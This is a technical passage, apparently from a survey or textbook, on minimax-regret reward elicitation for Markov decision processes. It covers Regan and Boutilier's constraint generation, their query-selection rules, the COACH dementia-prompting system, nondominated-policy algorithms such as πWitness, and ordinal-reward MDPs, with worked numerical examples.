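*Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2003) describes a problem that came from a collaboration with IBM. A data centre runs applications for several organisations, and a central program divides computing resources among local programs, each of which serves one group of customers. Contracts set payments for fast service and penalties for slow service, so any amount of resources has a definite value in expected revenue. A local program can calculate this value, but each calculation requires both optimisation and simulation. Calculating the whole revenue curve and sending it to the central program would be impractical.

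The user here is software, so answering a question takes computing time instead of patience. The reward is unknown because calculating it takes a lot of computation, not because it is a matter of taste, but this makes little difference to the planner.

Boutilier and colleagues asked for only a few points on each curve. They assumed that extra resources never reduce revenue, since a local program can leave a unit idle. If one unit brings in 5 and three units bring in 6, then two must bring in between 5 and 6, and the simulation for two is needed only if the remaining uncertainty could change the allocation. One of their examples divided 20 units between two local programs, and the figures for 10, 15 and 20 units were enough to show that the best share for one program lay between 10 and 15.

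Their model covered one allocation at a time. Regan and Boutilier turned it into an MDP with two servers, three units of resource and three levels of demand. A state records how many units each server has and how busy each server is. There are ten ways to divide three units between two servers, counting those that leave units unused, and nine combinations of demand, which makes 90 states. An action is a new division of the units, and it takes effect in the next period. Ten actions in each of 90 states give 900 state-action pairs. (The paper prints the condition on a division as "fewer than three units in total", which would allow only six divisions. The count of ten requires "at most three".)

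Demand at each server rises and falls at random, whatever the planner does. The reward in each period is

revenue of server 1 + revenue of server 2 − cost of any units taken away,

where each server's revenue depends on its own units and its own demand. The planner has to act before it sees the next period's demand, and it pays for moving units back and forth, so the best division now depends on what is likely to happen later.

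### Building a short list of worst cases

On paper, minimax regret is a linear program. The planner looks for frequencies f and a number δ, as small as possible, such that

r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every rival policy g and every r in R,

where f also obeys the flow equation. The trouble is the word "every". Even if the planner keeps only the corners of R, and for each corner only the rival that does best there, 2⁹⁰⁰ inequalities remain. Hardly any of them affect the answer, though. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a short list of inequalities, or an empty one, and add to it only when they have to. This is *constraint generation*, in a form that optimisers know as Benders' decomposition.

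Each round has two parts. The planner first solves the *master program*, which is the linear program above restricted to the listed pairs of g and r. This gives a policy f and a number δ. Because the imaginary opponent can use only the listed pairs, δ can't be higher than the true minimax regret.

The planner then holds f fixed and solves a *subproblem*, which finds the reward function in R and the rival policy that together give f the greatest regret. This regret is the true max regret of f, so it can't be lower than the minimax regret. If it equals the value of the master program, no policy has a lower max regret than f and the loop stops. Otherwise, the planner adds the new pair to the list and solves the master program again.

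The household robot needs three rounds. Let w again be the probability of going to the garden, and let the robot start from an arbitrary policy, which is to tidy forever.

| Round | w | δ from the master program | True max regret | Pair added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none yet | 13 | garden, r = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | tidying, r = 0 |
| 3 | 13/18 | 3.61 | 3.61 | none |

After the first round, the list contains one inequality, 13(1 − w) ≤ δ, and the master program satisfies it with δ = 0 by always choosing the garden (w = 1). The subproblem then finds the user who doesn't care about her garden, which adds 5w ≤ δ. With both inequalities, the master program returns the mixed policy from the previous section.

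The minimax regret also lies between the two figures at every stage, so a planner can stop early and still have a bound on how far its policy might be from optimal. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the figures shrank very quickly in the first rounds, and few inequalities were needed in all.

### What the integer variables do

The master program is about as easy to solve as an ordinary MDP. The subproblem is much harder, because r and g are both unknown and the regret contains their product, r · g. Linear programming can't handle a product of two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier get rid of it by describing the rival policy through its values instead of its frequencies:

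maximise α · V − r · f, subject to

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₜ P(t|s,a) V(t)

V(s) ≥ Q(s,a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + (1 − I(s,a)) M(s,a)

Σₐ I(s,a) = 1, with every I(s,a) equal to 0 or 1

Cr ≤ d.

Here α · V is the rival's value from the start, and r · f is the value of the planner's own policy. V has to be the best value that any policy can earn under r. The condition V ≥ Q alone doesn't ensure this, because the program makes V as large as the constraints allow. In the robot's hall, with r = 2, a value of 1,000 would satisfy the condition, because tidying once and then collecting 1,000 is worth 0.5 + 900 and the garden is worth 18, both below 1,000.

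The integer variables I(s,a) prevent this by acting as switches, exactly one of which is on in each state. For the action whose switch is on, the third condition becomes V ≤ Q, so V must equal that action's Q-value. For the other actions, M(s,a) is large enough that the condition always holds. Turning on the switch for the garden gives V = 18, the correct value, while turning on the one for tidying would require V = 5, which contradicts V ≥ 18. Only the best action can therefore have its switch on, and the conditions together reproduce the Bellman equation.

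M should still be as small as possible, because an M larger than necessary slows the solver. Regan and Boutilier set M to the state's value with every reward at its most favourable, minus the action's Q-value with every reward at its least favourable. In the hall, this gives 18 − 5 = 13 for tidying, 18 − 0 = 18 for the garden and 18 + 27 = 45 for the cellar.

A program of this kind, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, is called a *mixed-integer program*. The data centre's program has 900 switches, one for each state-action pair, and there are 10⁹⁰ ways to set them so that each state has one action. Solvers can skip most of these combinations, but in the 2009 tests computing time still grew faster than the number of states, and the exact method was practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier (2010) identify this program as the main bottleneck and replace it with a faster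 method, described in the next section. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, proposes another way to avoid it.

Exact computation is still hard in 2026. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* compares two exact methods on 13 test problems. Each problem has a short list of candidate MDPs instead of a continuous R, and allows only deterministic policies. Within five minutes per problem, a mixed-integer program proved its answer optimal on three problems and a purpose-built search did so on nine. The number of states is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the search took nine seconds on a maintenance problem with 501 states but ran out of time on a 36-state problem about crossing a frozen lake.

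### What the linear relaxation gives up

The simplest shortcut is to let the switches take fractional values. The subproblem then becomes an ordinary linear program, which a solver can finish quickly, but V can exceed what any policy can earn. In the robot's hall, setting the switch for tidying to 0.76, the one for the cellar to 0.24 and the one for the garden to 0 loosens every limit enough to allow V = 36, although no policy can earn more than 18.

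Regan and Boutilier discard this inflated value and keep only the reward function that comes with it, which still lies in R. They then solve an ordinary MDP for that reward function to find the true value the rival could earn. In the hall, the reward function has r = 2 and the true value is 18, which gives the correct regret of 13 for tidying.

In general, the relaxed program may pick a reward function that is bad for f without being the worst. The regret it gives is then too low, and the loop may stop before finding the policy with the smallest max regret. The planner still has a lower bound on the minimax regret, but the only upper bound comes from the inflated value and can be loose. In the hall it is 36 − 5 = 31, against a true regret of 13. Over 100 random problems of each size, the average error in max regret was small and didn't grow with the number of states. When Regan and Boutilier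 used the relaxation inside the full loop, the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent.

They also tried alternating between finding the best rival for a fixed reward and finding the reward that most favours that rival. This worked about as well in their tests, but it can stop before it reaches the largest regret. Suppose the robot goes to the garden with probability 0.9 and the search starts at r = 2. The best rival always chooses the garden, and r = 2 is also the reward that most favours this rival. The search therefore stops at a regret of 1.3, although the regret at r = 0 is 4.5.

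An approximate answer may be good enough for a planner that can ask questions, since its main task is to identify which rewards are worth asking about.

### Two rules for choosing the question

Every question in the experiments is a bound query about a single reward r(s,a), with the bound b at the midpoint of that reward's interval, so either answer halves the interval. If the user can't decide, the planner can record that the reward lies within some small distance of b. The planner must still choose which state-action pair to ask about. Δ(s,a) denotes the gap between the upper and lower limits of r(s,a).

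*Halve the largest gap* picks the pair with the largest Δ(s,a). It ignores what the planner might do, so it requires computing minimax regret only to decide when to stop.

The *current-solution rule* weights each gap by how often a policy visits the pair. It picks the pair with the largest value of

max { f(s,a) Δ(s,a), g(s,a) Δ(s,a) },

where f is the minimax regret policy and g is the rival from the last subproblem. If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, then r(s,a) contributes nothing to the regret of one against the other, and the pair scores zero.

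In the house example, suppose that r is really 0.6. A planner that halves the largest gap asks first about the cellar, whose gap drops from 3.4 to 1.7, then about the garden, whose gap is 2, and keeps alternating between the two. It needs ten questions to establish that the garden is the right choice, and five of them are about the cellar, which it will never enter. Under the current-solution rule, the cellar scores zero because neither f nor g goes there, so the planner needs only the five questions about the garden.

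The rule can lead the planner to ask about a reward that doesn't affect the decision. The regret of f against g is the sum of (g − f) times r, so a reward that both policies collect equally often cancels out. But the rule uses the larger of the two frequencies, not the difference between them. Suppose the robot had to sweep the porch, for an unknown reward, before doing anything else. Every policy would sweep it once, so the answer couldn't change what the robot should do, but the planner would still ask about the porch if its gap were wide enough. Halving intervals is also wasteful when, as in the house, the decision depends on a single threshold. Regan and Boutilier present both rules as simple, short-sighted heuristics that take little computation.

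Whichever rule it uses, the planner asks a question, narrows R, recomputes the minimax regret policy and repeats. In Regan and Boutilier's 2011 version, it stops when minimax regret falls below a level the designer sets.

### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier first tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions, 50 unknown rewards and γ = 0.95. They drew a true value for each reward, put an interval of random width around it, and had a simulated user answer every question from the true values. They ran four planners, combining each of the two rules with each of two ways to choose a policy, minimax regret and maximin. After every question they recorded the policy's worst-case value and its max regret. They also recorded its *true regret*, the loss against the best policy for the true rewards, which a real planner couldn't know.

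The planner that combined minimax regret with the current-solution rule did best. On average it brought max regret to zero, and so proved its policy optimal, after fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, so about half the questions mainly served to prove that the policy was good.

At the end, 67.8 per cent of the total length of the intervals remained. Halve-the-largest-gap left only 15.6 per cent, so it had learned much more about the user's rewards, but it had reduced regret more slowly. If all the intervals had been equally long, leaving 67.8 per cent would be like learning 16 of the 50 rewards exactly and nothing about the other 34. The record of questions is consistent with this, since the planner never asked about most of the pairs but asked about a few up to eight times.

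The maximin planners did worse even on worst-case value, the quantity they were designed to maximise, except very early on. The house example suggests one reason. A maximin robot tidies, so it collects only a reward it already knows. The current-solution rule then gives every pair a score of zero, and the robot has no basis for choosing between a question about the garden and one about the cellar. With minimax regret, the rival's policy draws attention to rewards that the planner's own policy misses.

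The next experiment, on the server problem, used the relaxed subproblem, which took under three seconds per computation. Max regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four state-action pairs. On average, the regret-based planner's questions covered 106.5 distinct pairs, or 12 per cent of the total, compared with 68 per cent for the maximin planner with the same rule.

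These results support the central claim that a planner can find a good policy while most of the reward function stays unknown. The evidence on max regret is weaker for the servers than for the random MDPs, because the relaxed figures can understate it. The true regret figures don't have this problem, since they were computed from the true rewards. The experiments didn't include a planner that uses a prior and picks questions by their expected value, so they can't show whether minimax regret is the best guide to choosing questions or only better than maximin.

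### Wrong answers and tiring questions

The simulated user never made a mistake, and the method depends on this, because any wrong answer permanently rules out the true reward function, as the commuter's would have. Suppose a user with r = 0 mistakenly agrees that her garden is worth at least 1. The robot goes to the garden, calculates that its max regret is now zero and stops asking. She loses 5, whereas she would have lost 3.61 on average under the mixed policy without any questions. If a user has a 99 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, she has only a 37 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake.

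Not every mistake leads to a bad policy, and choosing questions carefully may be even more useful when answers are unreliable. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tests this in a simulated human–robot system that learns from expressed preferences. The system needed 958 randomly chosen queries to reduce errors in predicted preferences to 10 per cent, but only 413 with the best selection rule. With noisier answers it needed more queries, and the relative advantage of choosing them well increased. But that system keeps a probability distribution over rewards, so a wrong answer lowers the probability of the true rewards without ruling them out. Regan and Boutilier name noisy answers as an important next step for their own model.

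Bound queries suit a server better than a person. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* argues that they can be hard to answer and proposes asking users to compare collections of rewards instead, an approach discussed in a later section. A planner that asks eight times about one reward narrows its interval to 1/256 of the original width. A person would have to answer a series of standard gambles whose probabilities differ by less and less, and the evidence on anchoring and on standard gambles gives little reason to expect the last few answers to mean much. The 2009 model also doesn't stop a user from confusing reward with long-term value.

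### Nine hundred rewards or twenty-four

A less obvious weakness of the server experiment is that its 900 rewards depend on only 24 unknown revenues. Each of the two servers can have zero to three units and face three levels of demand, so it has 12 possible revenues. Each reward is the sum of two of these revenues minus a known cost. The ten actions available in a state have the same revenue, so an exact reward for one would give the other nine by subtraction.

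Regan and Boutilier ignored these links and gave each of the 900 rewards its own interval. They also left out the assumption that revenue never falls as units are added, although they had stated it as part of the problem. A server that runs a simulation gets an actual number, but a yes-or-no answer conveys little of that information. If each server reported its 12 revenues, 24 simulations would determine the whole reward function. The regret-based planner instead asked about 200 questions, and neither server could have answered one alone because each question concerned their combined revenue.

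For this data centre, then, asking for everything would have been the better plan. The experiment is better read as a test of the selection rule on a problem with many unrelated rewards, where the rule did well. A larger centre with five servers, 20 units and three levels of demand would have 315 revenues, enough to make selective questioning worthwhile if each takes a long simulation. But it would also have about 13 million states, far too many for a program with a switch for every state-action pair, so the planner would have to work with the 315 revenues directly. Regan and Boutilier return to the data centre in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, with methods for rewards that are sums of separate parts.

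## Prompting people with dementia through daily tasks: using the structure of the reward

In the data centre problem, the planner treated 900 rewards as unrelated, although 24 revenues determined all of them. Regan and Boutilier later used such structure from the start for a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks. The system's reward is a sum of four parts with 12 unknown numbers in total. With so few unknowns, a planner can work out in advance many of the policies that might be best, and then compute minimax regret quickly enough to keep up with a user answering questions.

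### When to prompt and when to call for help

Older adults with dementia often can't remember how to complete daily tasks and need a caregiver to guide them. In *A Planning System Based on Markov Decision Processes to Guide People with Dementia*, Boger, Hoey and colleagues (2006) examined a computerised guide that could reduce their reliance on caregivers. The system, COACH, follows a person through the steps of handwashing: turning on the tap, wetting, soaping and rinsing the hands, and turning the tap off. At each moment it can stay silent, give a spoken or visual prompt, or call the caregiver.

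Prompting a person too early takes away some of their independence, and prompting too late leaves them stuck at the sink. The right balance differs from person to person. Boger, Poupart and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* that a prompting system must account for individual needs and preferences. But according to a research proposal by Regan, practitioners found it difficult to write down COACH's rewards by hand.

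In 2011 Regan and Boutilier used a simplified COACH with a general task of 14 steps. A state consists of the number of steps the person has completed (t, from 0 to 14), the delay so far on the current step (d, from 0 to "5 or more"), and the level of prompt, if any, that has already failed at this step. The seven actions are silence (0), five increasingly intrusive prompts (1 to 5), and calling the caregiver (6). After each action, the person either moves on to the next step, which resets the delay and the record of failed prompts, or stalls, which adds one to the delay. More intrusive prompts make progress more likely, while a long delay or a prompt that has already failed makes it less likely.

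The reward is

r(s,a) = goal(t) + progress(d) + delay(d) + prompt(a).

The goal part is a large positive number once the person has finished the task and zero before that. The progress part is a small positive number when the person has just reached a new step (d = 0). The other two parts are negative: a small penalty for each length of delay and a penalty for each level of prompt, including the call to the caregiver. A failed prompt affects what is likely to happen next but has no reward of its own.

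A caregiver has to supply these numbers. The system interrupts her when it calls her (action 6), so she and the person at the sink may disagree about how undesirable a call is.

### What a sum of parts saves, and what it assumes

The three variables allow up to 15 × 6 × 7 = 630 states. With seven actions, a table with a separate reward for each state and action would have up to 4,410 entries. The sum needs 13 numbers: one for the goal, one for progress, five for the delays, and six for the prompts and the call. Regan and Boutilier report 12 unknowns but don't list them. They may have used one of the 13 as the unit for the others, since the scale of rewards is arbitrary.

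If the reward is a sum of separate terms for delay and prompting, a prompt is equally unwelcome however long the person has been stuck. To test this, a planner could ask the caregiver to choose between two coin tosses. The first leads either to a long delay with a stern prompt or to no delay with no prompt. The second leads either to a long delay with no prompt or to no delay with a stern prompt. Both give each delay and each prompt the same probability, so anyone with an additive reward is indifferent between them. A caregiver who finds a stern prompt reasonable after a long delay but insulting when there has been no delay would choose the first, and no additive reward could represent her preferences.

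A planner can accommodate her by using larger parts. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses sums whose parts may overlap and may each cover several attributes. One part covering delay and prompt together would have 6 × 7 = 42 entries, which is more than 11 but far fewer than 4,410.

For the simple additive case, they write the utility of an outcome as

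u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each *local value* vᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of attribute i to 1 for the best, and the weight λᵢ is how much the total increases when attribute i goes from its worst level to its best. Learning the local values requires different questions from learning the weights.

A question about a local value involves only one attribute. For example, the caregiver could be asked whether, with everything else the same, she would prefer a delay of two periods for certain or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of no delay and a 30 per cent chance of the longest delay. If she prefers the two-period delay, v(2) is at least 0.7. She can also compare two levels directly, such as two prompts, which gives an inequality between their local values. Such questions suit people, who have difficulty weighing more than five or six attributes at once.

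To learn the weights, the planner has to ask the user about trade-offs between attributes. For example, it can describe a case with the longest delay and a call to the caregiver, the worst outcome on each attribute, and ask which one she would remove if she could remove only one. If she chooses the delay, its weight is at least as large as the weight of prompting. This answer only orders the weights. To get bounds on a weight, the planner has to offer a gamble between the best and worst overall outcomes, which is the hardest kind of question to answer.

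Braziunas and Boutilier compared these questions in simulation. One test problem was choosing a rental car with 26 attributes, which gives 61 billion possible configurations but only 378 utility parameters. Bound questions about single parts, each covering at most five attributes, reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Comparisons within a part worked well for the first ten or so questions and less well after that. Only the planners that also asked about trade-offs reduced regret to zero. The easy questions therefore removed most of the regret, but the test used only 20 simulated users and a single choice instead of a series.

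In an MDP, "everything else the same" has to include what happens afterwards. Otherwise, a caregiver comparing a stern prompt with a gentle one may prefer the stern one because it gets the hands washed sooner, which is a judgment about value rather than immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* extends additive elicitation to MDPs. It develops rules for choosing questions and exact and approximate algorithms for minimax regret, and evaluates them on the data centre and on assistive technology.

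### Policies that could turn out to be best

A constructed example with one unknown shows how the planner can exploit a small reward dimension. A person is stuck at one step of the task, and γ = 0.9. In each period the system waits, prompts gently, prompts sternly or calls the caregiver, and the person moves on with probability 1/9, 4/9, 7/9 or 1 respectively. Each use of these actions carries a penalty of 0, 3, 8 or 11 respectively. Every period spent at the step adds a further penalty x, an unknown number between 0 and 8 that represents how much the caregiver minds delay. The example ends once the person moves on.

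If the system repeats one action until the person moves on, the expected discounted number of periods at the step is 1/(1 − 0.9 × the chance of stalling).

| Policy | Periods at the step | Value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | −5x | x is at most 2 |
| Prompt gently | 2 | −2x − 6 | x is from 2 to 5 |
| Prompt sternly | 1.25 | −1.25x − 10 | never |
| Call the caregiver | 1 | −x − 11 | x is at least 5 |

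Waiting, gentle prompting and calling are *nondominated*, because each is optimal for at least one reward function in R. Stern prompting is dominated. It comes closest to optimal at x = 5, where it is still 0.25 worse than the alternatives.

Plotted against x, each policy's value is a straight line. The optimal value at each x is given by the highest line, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at x = 2 and x = 5 and get less steep from left to right. The optimal value is therefore a piecewise linear, convex function of the reward. With 12 unknowns, the lines become flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space, but the optimal value is still piecewise linear and convex because every policy's value f · r is linear in r.

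This shape helps with minimax regret. Whatever reward function r the imaginary opponent picks against the planner's policy f, the most damaging rival g is a policy that is optimal for r, and such a policy is by definition nondominated. A planner with a complete list of nondominated policies can therefore skip the mixed-integer program that took up most of the computing time in the server problem. For each g on the list, it solves

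maximise r · g − r · f over r, subject to Cr ≤ d.

Since g is fixed, the problem no longer contains a product of two unknowns and is a small linear program. The largest result over the list is the max regret of f. On random problems with three to seven states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that this method took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. They also tried putting all the nondominated policies into one large linear program, as Xu and Mannor had proposed, but that took over 100 seconds once there were more than 1,000 policies.

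### Finding them with πWitness

The remaining problem is how to get the list. Regan and Boutilier borrowed from work on *partially observable* MDPs, in which the planner can't see the current state and knows only the probability of each state. The optimal value in such an MDP is a piecewise linear, convex function of those probabilities, and researchers already had algorithms for finding the policies that make up its pieces.

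The πWitness algorithm starts with any reward function in R, solves the ordinary MDP for it, and adds the optimal policy to a list of policies. It then tries *local adjustments* to the listed policies. Each adjustment takes a different action once, in one state, and follows the old policy from then on. For each adjustment, a linear program looks for a *witness*, a reward function in R for which the adjusted policy is better than every policy on the list. If there is one, πWitness solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy to the list. It stops when no adjustment of any listed policy has a witness.

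In the example, suppose the algorithm starts at x = 0, where waiting is optimal. Prompting gently once and then waiting is worth −3.5x − 3. Its advantage over waiting is greatest at x = 8, so x = 8 is the witness, and the best policy there is to call the caregiver. The same adjustment must now be better than both waiting and calling. Its advantage over both is greatest at x = 2.75, where the two listed policies are each worth −13.75 and the adjusted one is worth −12.625. The best policy at x = 2.75 is gentle prompting, which completes the list.

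πWitness can't stop too early. Suppose that, for some reward function r, the optimal policy is better than everything on the list. The best listed policy for r is then not optimal, so some change of a single action improves it. The improved policy is better than the whole list at r, which makes r a witness.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. So although computing minimax regret is NP-hard in general, it is easy for any class of problems with few nondominated policies.

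### An error bound from the corners

If there are too many nondominated policies to list, the planner has to stop with a partial list. πWitness doesn't measure how much is missing from that list, but the nondominated region vertex algorithm, which Regan and Boutilier published the following year, does.

Each policy on a partial list has a region of R where it is the best policy listed. Let the error at r be the optimal value for r minus the value of the best listed policy. Inside one region, the error is a convex function minus a linear one, so it is convex and must be largest at a corner. The algorithm therefore solves the MDP only at the corners, finds the corner with the largest error ε, and adds the policy that is optimal there. This creates new regions with new corners, and the algorithm repeats these steps until ε is small enough.

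If the algorithm starts again with only waiting on its list, the region for waiting is the whole interval from 0 to 8. At x = 8, waiting is worth −40 and calling is worth −19, so ε = 21 and the algorithm adds calling. The two regions now meet at x = 2.75, where gentle prompting is worth −11.5 and both waiting and calling are worth −13.75. So ε = 2.25, and no unlisted policy could beat the best listed one by more than that at any x. After the algorithm adds gentle prompting, the corners are at x = 0, 2, 5 and 8, and the error is zero at all of them.

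A partial list leads the planner to underestimate max regret, because the opponent might prefer a rival that isn't on it. But the underestimate can't exceed ε. If M is the minimax regret that the planner computes from the list, the true max regret of its policy is at most M + ε. M itself can't be higher than the true minimax regret, so the policy's max regret is within ε of the best possible. (Regan and Boutilier give 2ε for this last gap, but their definitions already imply ε.)

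With waiting and calling on the list, M is 5.25. The planner attains it by choosing once at random, with probability 7/8 for gentle prompting and 1/8 for waiting. Gentle prompting is allowed because the list restricts only the opponent. The planner can guarantee a maximum regret of at most 5.25 + 2.25 = 7.5. This bound can be quite cautious, as the true maximum regret here is 5.25. The regret is largest at x = 0 and x = 8, and the best policies for those values are both on the list.

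On random problems with 128 states, the error fell to well under 1 per cent of its starting level after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1 per cent after 2,000. The region vertex algorithm was also faster than πWitness on small problems, although the difference shrank as the reward dimension increased. Listing all the corners of a region takes exponential time in the worst case.

### How many policies there are

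For random problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier counted the nondominated policies and timed πWitness.

| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies (mean) | Time for πWitness (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states made much less difference. With a reward that depended on two yes-or-no features, problems with four states had 3.5 nondominated policies on average and problems with 64 states had 11. The counts varied widely, however. At dimension 8, the standard deviation was 5,514, almost as large as the mean.

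The reward dimension matters so much because, with an additive reward, a policy's value depends only on a few totals. For COACH these include the discounted number of periods at each length of delay and the number of prompts at each level. Every caregiver values two policies equally if they produce the same totals, even if the policies act differently in hundreds of states. With so few totals, only a few policies can be extreme enough in them to be optimal for any caregiver. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, likewise separate the possible value vectors from the unknown weights and treat each as a polytope.

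COACH has a reward dimension of 12, so a complete list of policies would be very long, but a planner rarely needs one. Regan and Boutilier changed πWitness to work first on the policies that had improved the optimal value most when they were added to the list. On problems with 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, 500 policies were enough to compute minimax regret to within 2 per cent, and each computation took under 0.4 seconds. Finding the 500 policies took almost two hours, but the planner can do this before it asks the user any questions.

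### Oh and Kim's walk through the reward set

The geometric traversal algorithm of Oh and Kim finds nondominated policies faster. The regions where different policies are optimal tile R. A policy is optimal as long as no change to it would increase the expected reward. This condition is a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, which define the edges of the policy's region. The algorithm starts at any reward function, computes the edges of the region containing it, steps just across each edge, and solves the ordinary MDP there. If the optimal policy is new, the algorithm repeats the procedure from that policy's region.

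In the example, the procedure would start at x = 0, where waiting is optimal. As x increases, one gentle prompt becomes better than waiting at x = 2, one stern prompt at 2.67 and a call at 2.75, so waiting stops being optimal at 2. Gentle prompting is then optimal up to x = 5, and calling is optimal beyond that.

The work at each tile doesn't depend on how many policies are already on the list, so the running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies. In πWitness, the linear programs get larger with every policy found. Oh and Kim report speeds typically several orders of magnitude higher on the larger test problems.

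An approximate version follows random straight lines through R and records the tiles they cross. On problems with 64 states, it computed minimax regret to within 10 per cent in 19 seconds and to within 1 per cent in 33 seconds. πWitness took 147 seconds to get within 10 per cent and still wasn't within 1 per cent after 20 minutes. But the approximate version needed 575 policies to get within 10 per cent, compared with 56 for πWitness, because it doesn't direct its search towards the policies that matter most. A longer list slows elicitation, since the planner solves one linear program per listed policy, several times over, after every answer. The approximate version also lacks the error bound of the region vertex algorithm, and Oh and Kim didn't test it against that algorithm.

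Oh and Kim probably count dimensions differently from Regan and Boutilier, which may be why they report an average of 10,697 nondominated policies at dimension 4 and Regan and Boutilier report only 10. A reward that depends on two yes-or-no features has four numbers, two for each feature, and the 2010 paper calls such a reward two-dimensional in one experiment and four-dimensional in the next. If Oh and Kim count features, their 10,697 should be compared with Regan and Boutilier's 6,116, and their 1,252 at dimension 3 with Regan and Boutilier's 760.

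### Updating the list while the caregiver thinks

Every answer from the user removes part of R, and some policies on the list are then no longer optimal for any remaining reward. Suppose the caregiver says that the penalty x for a period of delay is at most 4. Calling her was only worthwhile when x was at least 5, so the planner can replace that policy on the list with gentle prompting. The list still has two policies, so computing regret takes no longer, but the error in the result falls from 2.25 to zero.

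Regan and Boutilier built this into the elicitation loop. Before asking anything, the planner prepares a partial list of policies. It chooses questions with the current-solution rule, and after each answer it removes dominated policies and runs the region vertex algorithm on what is left of R to add new policies. Checking whether to remove a policy usually takes little computation, because the planner stores the reward function at which it found each policy to be optimal and keeps the policy if that function is still in R. Otherwise, it solves a small linear program to decide. The planner can do all this while the user considers the next question.

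For COACH, they limited the list so that computing minimax regret took no more than a second. The list could then hold less than 5 per cent of all nondominated policies. They compared a planner that kept its original list throughout with one that had ten seconds per question to update it. They measured the guaranteed limit on max regret, M + ε, as a percentage of its level before any questions.

| | Fixed list | Updated list |
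|---|---|---|
| Questions to bring the limit down to 20 per cent | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stalled near 18 per cent after about 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

Regan and Boutilier conclude that the optimal policy is impossible to find with the fixed list. Strictly, though, the experiment shows only that the guarantee stalled. In the example, suppose the planner's list retains the options of waiting and calling the caregiver, and the caregiver's answers show that x is close to 7. The planner calls the caregiver, which is the right choice, and M falls to zero. Yet if it keeps adding the ε of 2.25 that it computed at the start, its limit never drops below 2.25, which is 30 per cent of the original 7.5. The COACH policy may likewise have been better than 18 per cent suggests, but Regan and Boutilier didn't report its true regret, which would have settled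 the matter.

Even so, the guarantee matters in practice, because the planner stops asking questions once the limit is low enough. With a fixed list and a target of 10 per cent, it would never stop.

### No caregivers in the experiment

Regan and Boutilier took the answers from simulated users who knew the true rewards and made no mistakes, and they don't report questioning any caregivers. They generated the initial bounds on the rewards at random, much as they had for their artificial problems. They also assumed the ten-second wait, which is probably a little short for someone who has to think about a gamble. A slower user would give the planner more time to improve its list.

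Sixty questions for 12 unknowns is five per unknown, many more than in the random problems of 2009, where fewer than two per reward were enough. This is probably because the same 12 numbers recur across states in COACH, leaving few irrelevant rewards to skip. Five questions per unknown would also be enough to halve all 12 intervals five times, to 1/32 of their original width, without any rule for choosing questions. The experiment compared two ways of maintaining a list but tested only one way of choosing questions, so it can't show that careful selection saved the caregiver any effort. The early results are more encouraging, since about one question per unknown removed 80 per cent of the guaranteed loss.

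For simplicity, the experiment also asked only bound queries about the reward of a whole state-action pair, not the one-attribute and trade-off questions that an additive reward allows. A caregiver might have to say whether the reward is at least −4 when someone is two periods late on step 6 and gets a level-3 prompt. To answer, the caregiver would have to judge the delay and the prompt together and put a number on the result.

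## A tutor who can compare rewards but not give numbers

A caregiver may know that a stern prompt is worse than a gentle one even if she can't say whether a prompt is worth −4. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, by Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, gives the example of a doctor who might describe one patient as critical and another as doing well but would hardly put a number on either. Researchers in this area call such a user a *tutor*. The planner starts from the tutor's ranking of the rewards and asks her to compare collections of them.

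### From an order to a vector of counts

In an *ordinal-reward MDP*, the reward for each state-action pair is one of k levels, r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ. The level of every pair is known, but the values of the levels are not. Because the scale of rewards is arbitrary, the planner can set r₁ = 0 and rₖ = 1, which leaves k − 2 unknown values. If there are only two levels, such as "at the goal" and "not at the goal", this sets both values, so the planner doesn't need to ask the tutor anything.

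With three reward levels, the order is no longer enough. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) shows this with a two-state problem. For a concrete version, suppose a café owner employs a pianist. When the pianist is fresh, he can play a quiet set, which gives a decent evening and leaves him fresh, or a virtuoso set, which gives an excellent evening but leaves him exhausted half the time. When he is exhausted, he takes the next evening off, which makes it a dull one, and comes back fresh. The discount factor is 0.5.

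Weng first tries rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three levels. If the pianist starts fresh, virtuoso sets are then worth 3.2 and quiet sets 2. With rewards of 0, 9 and 10, virtuoso sets are worth 16 and quiet sets 18. The best policy changes even though both choices of rewards rank the evenings in the same order.

To find where the switch happens, the planner can count evenings. Let nᵢ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy earns level i, which is the sum of f(s,a) over all pairs with that reward. In the order dull, decent, excellent, the counts are

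quiet sets: n = (0, 2, 0)

virtuoso sets: n = (0.4, 0, 1.6).

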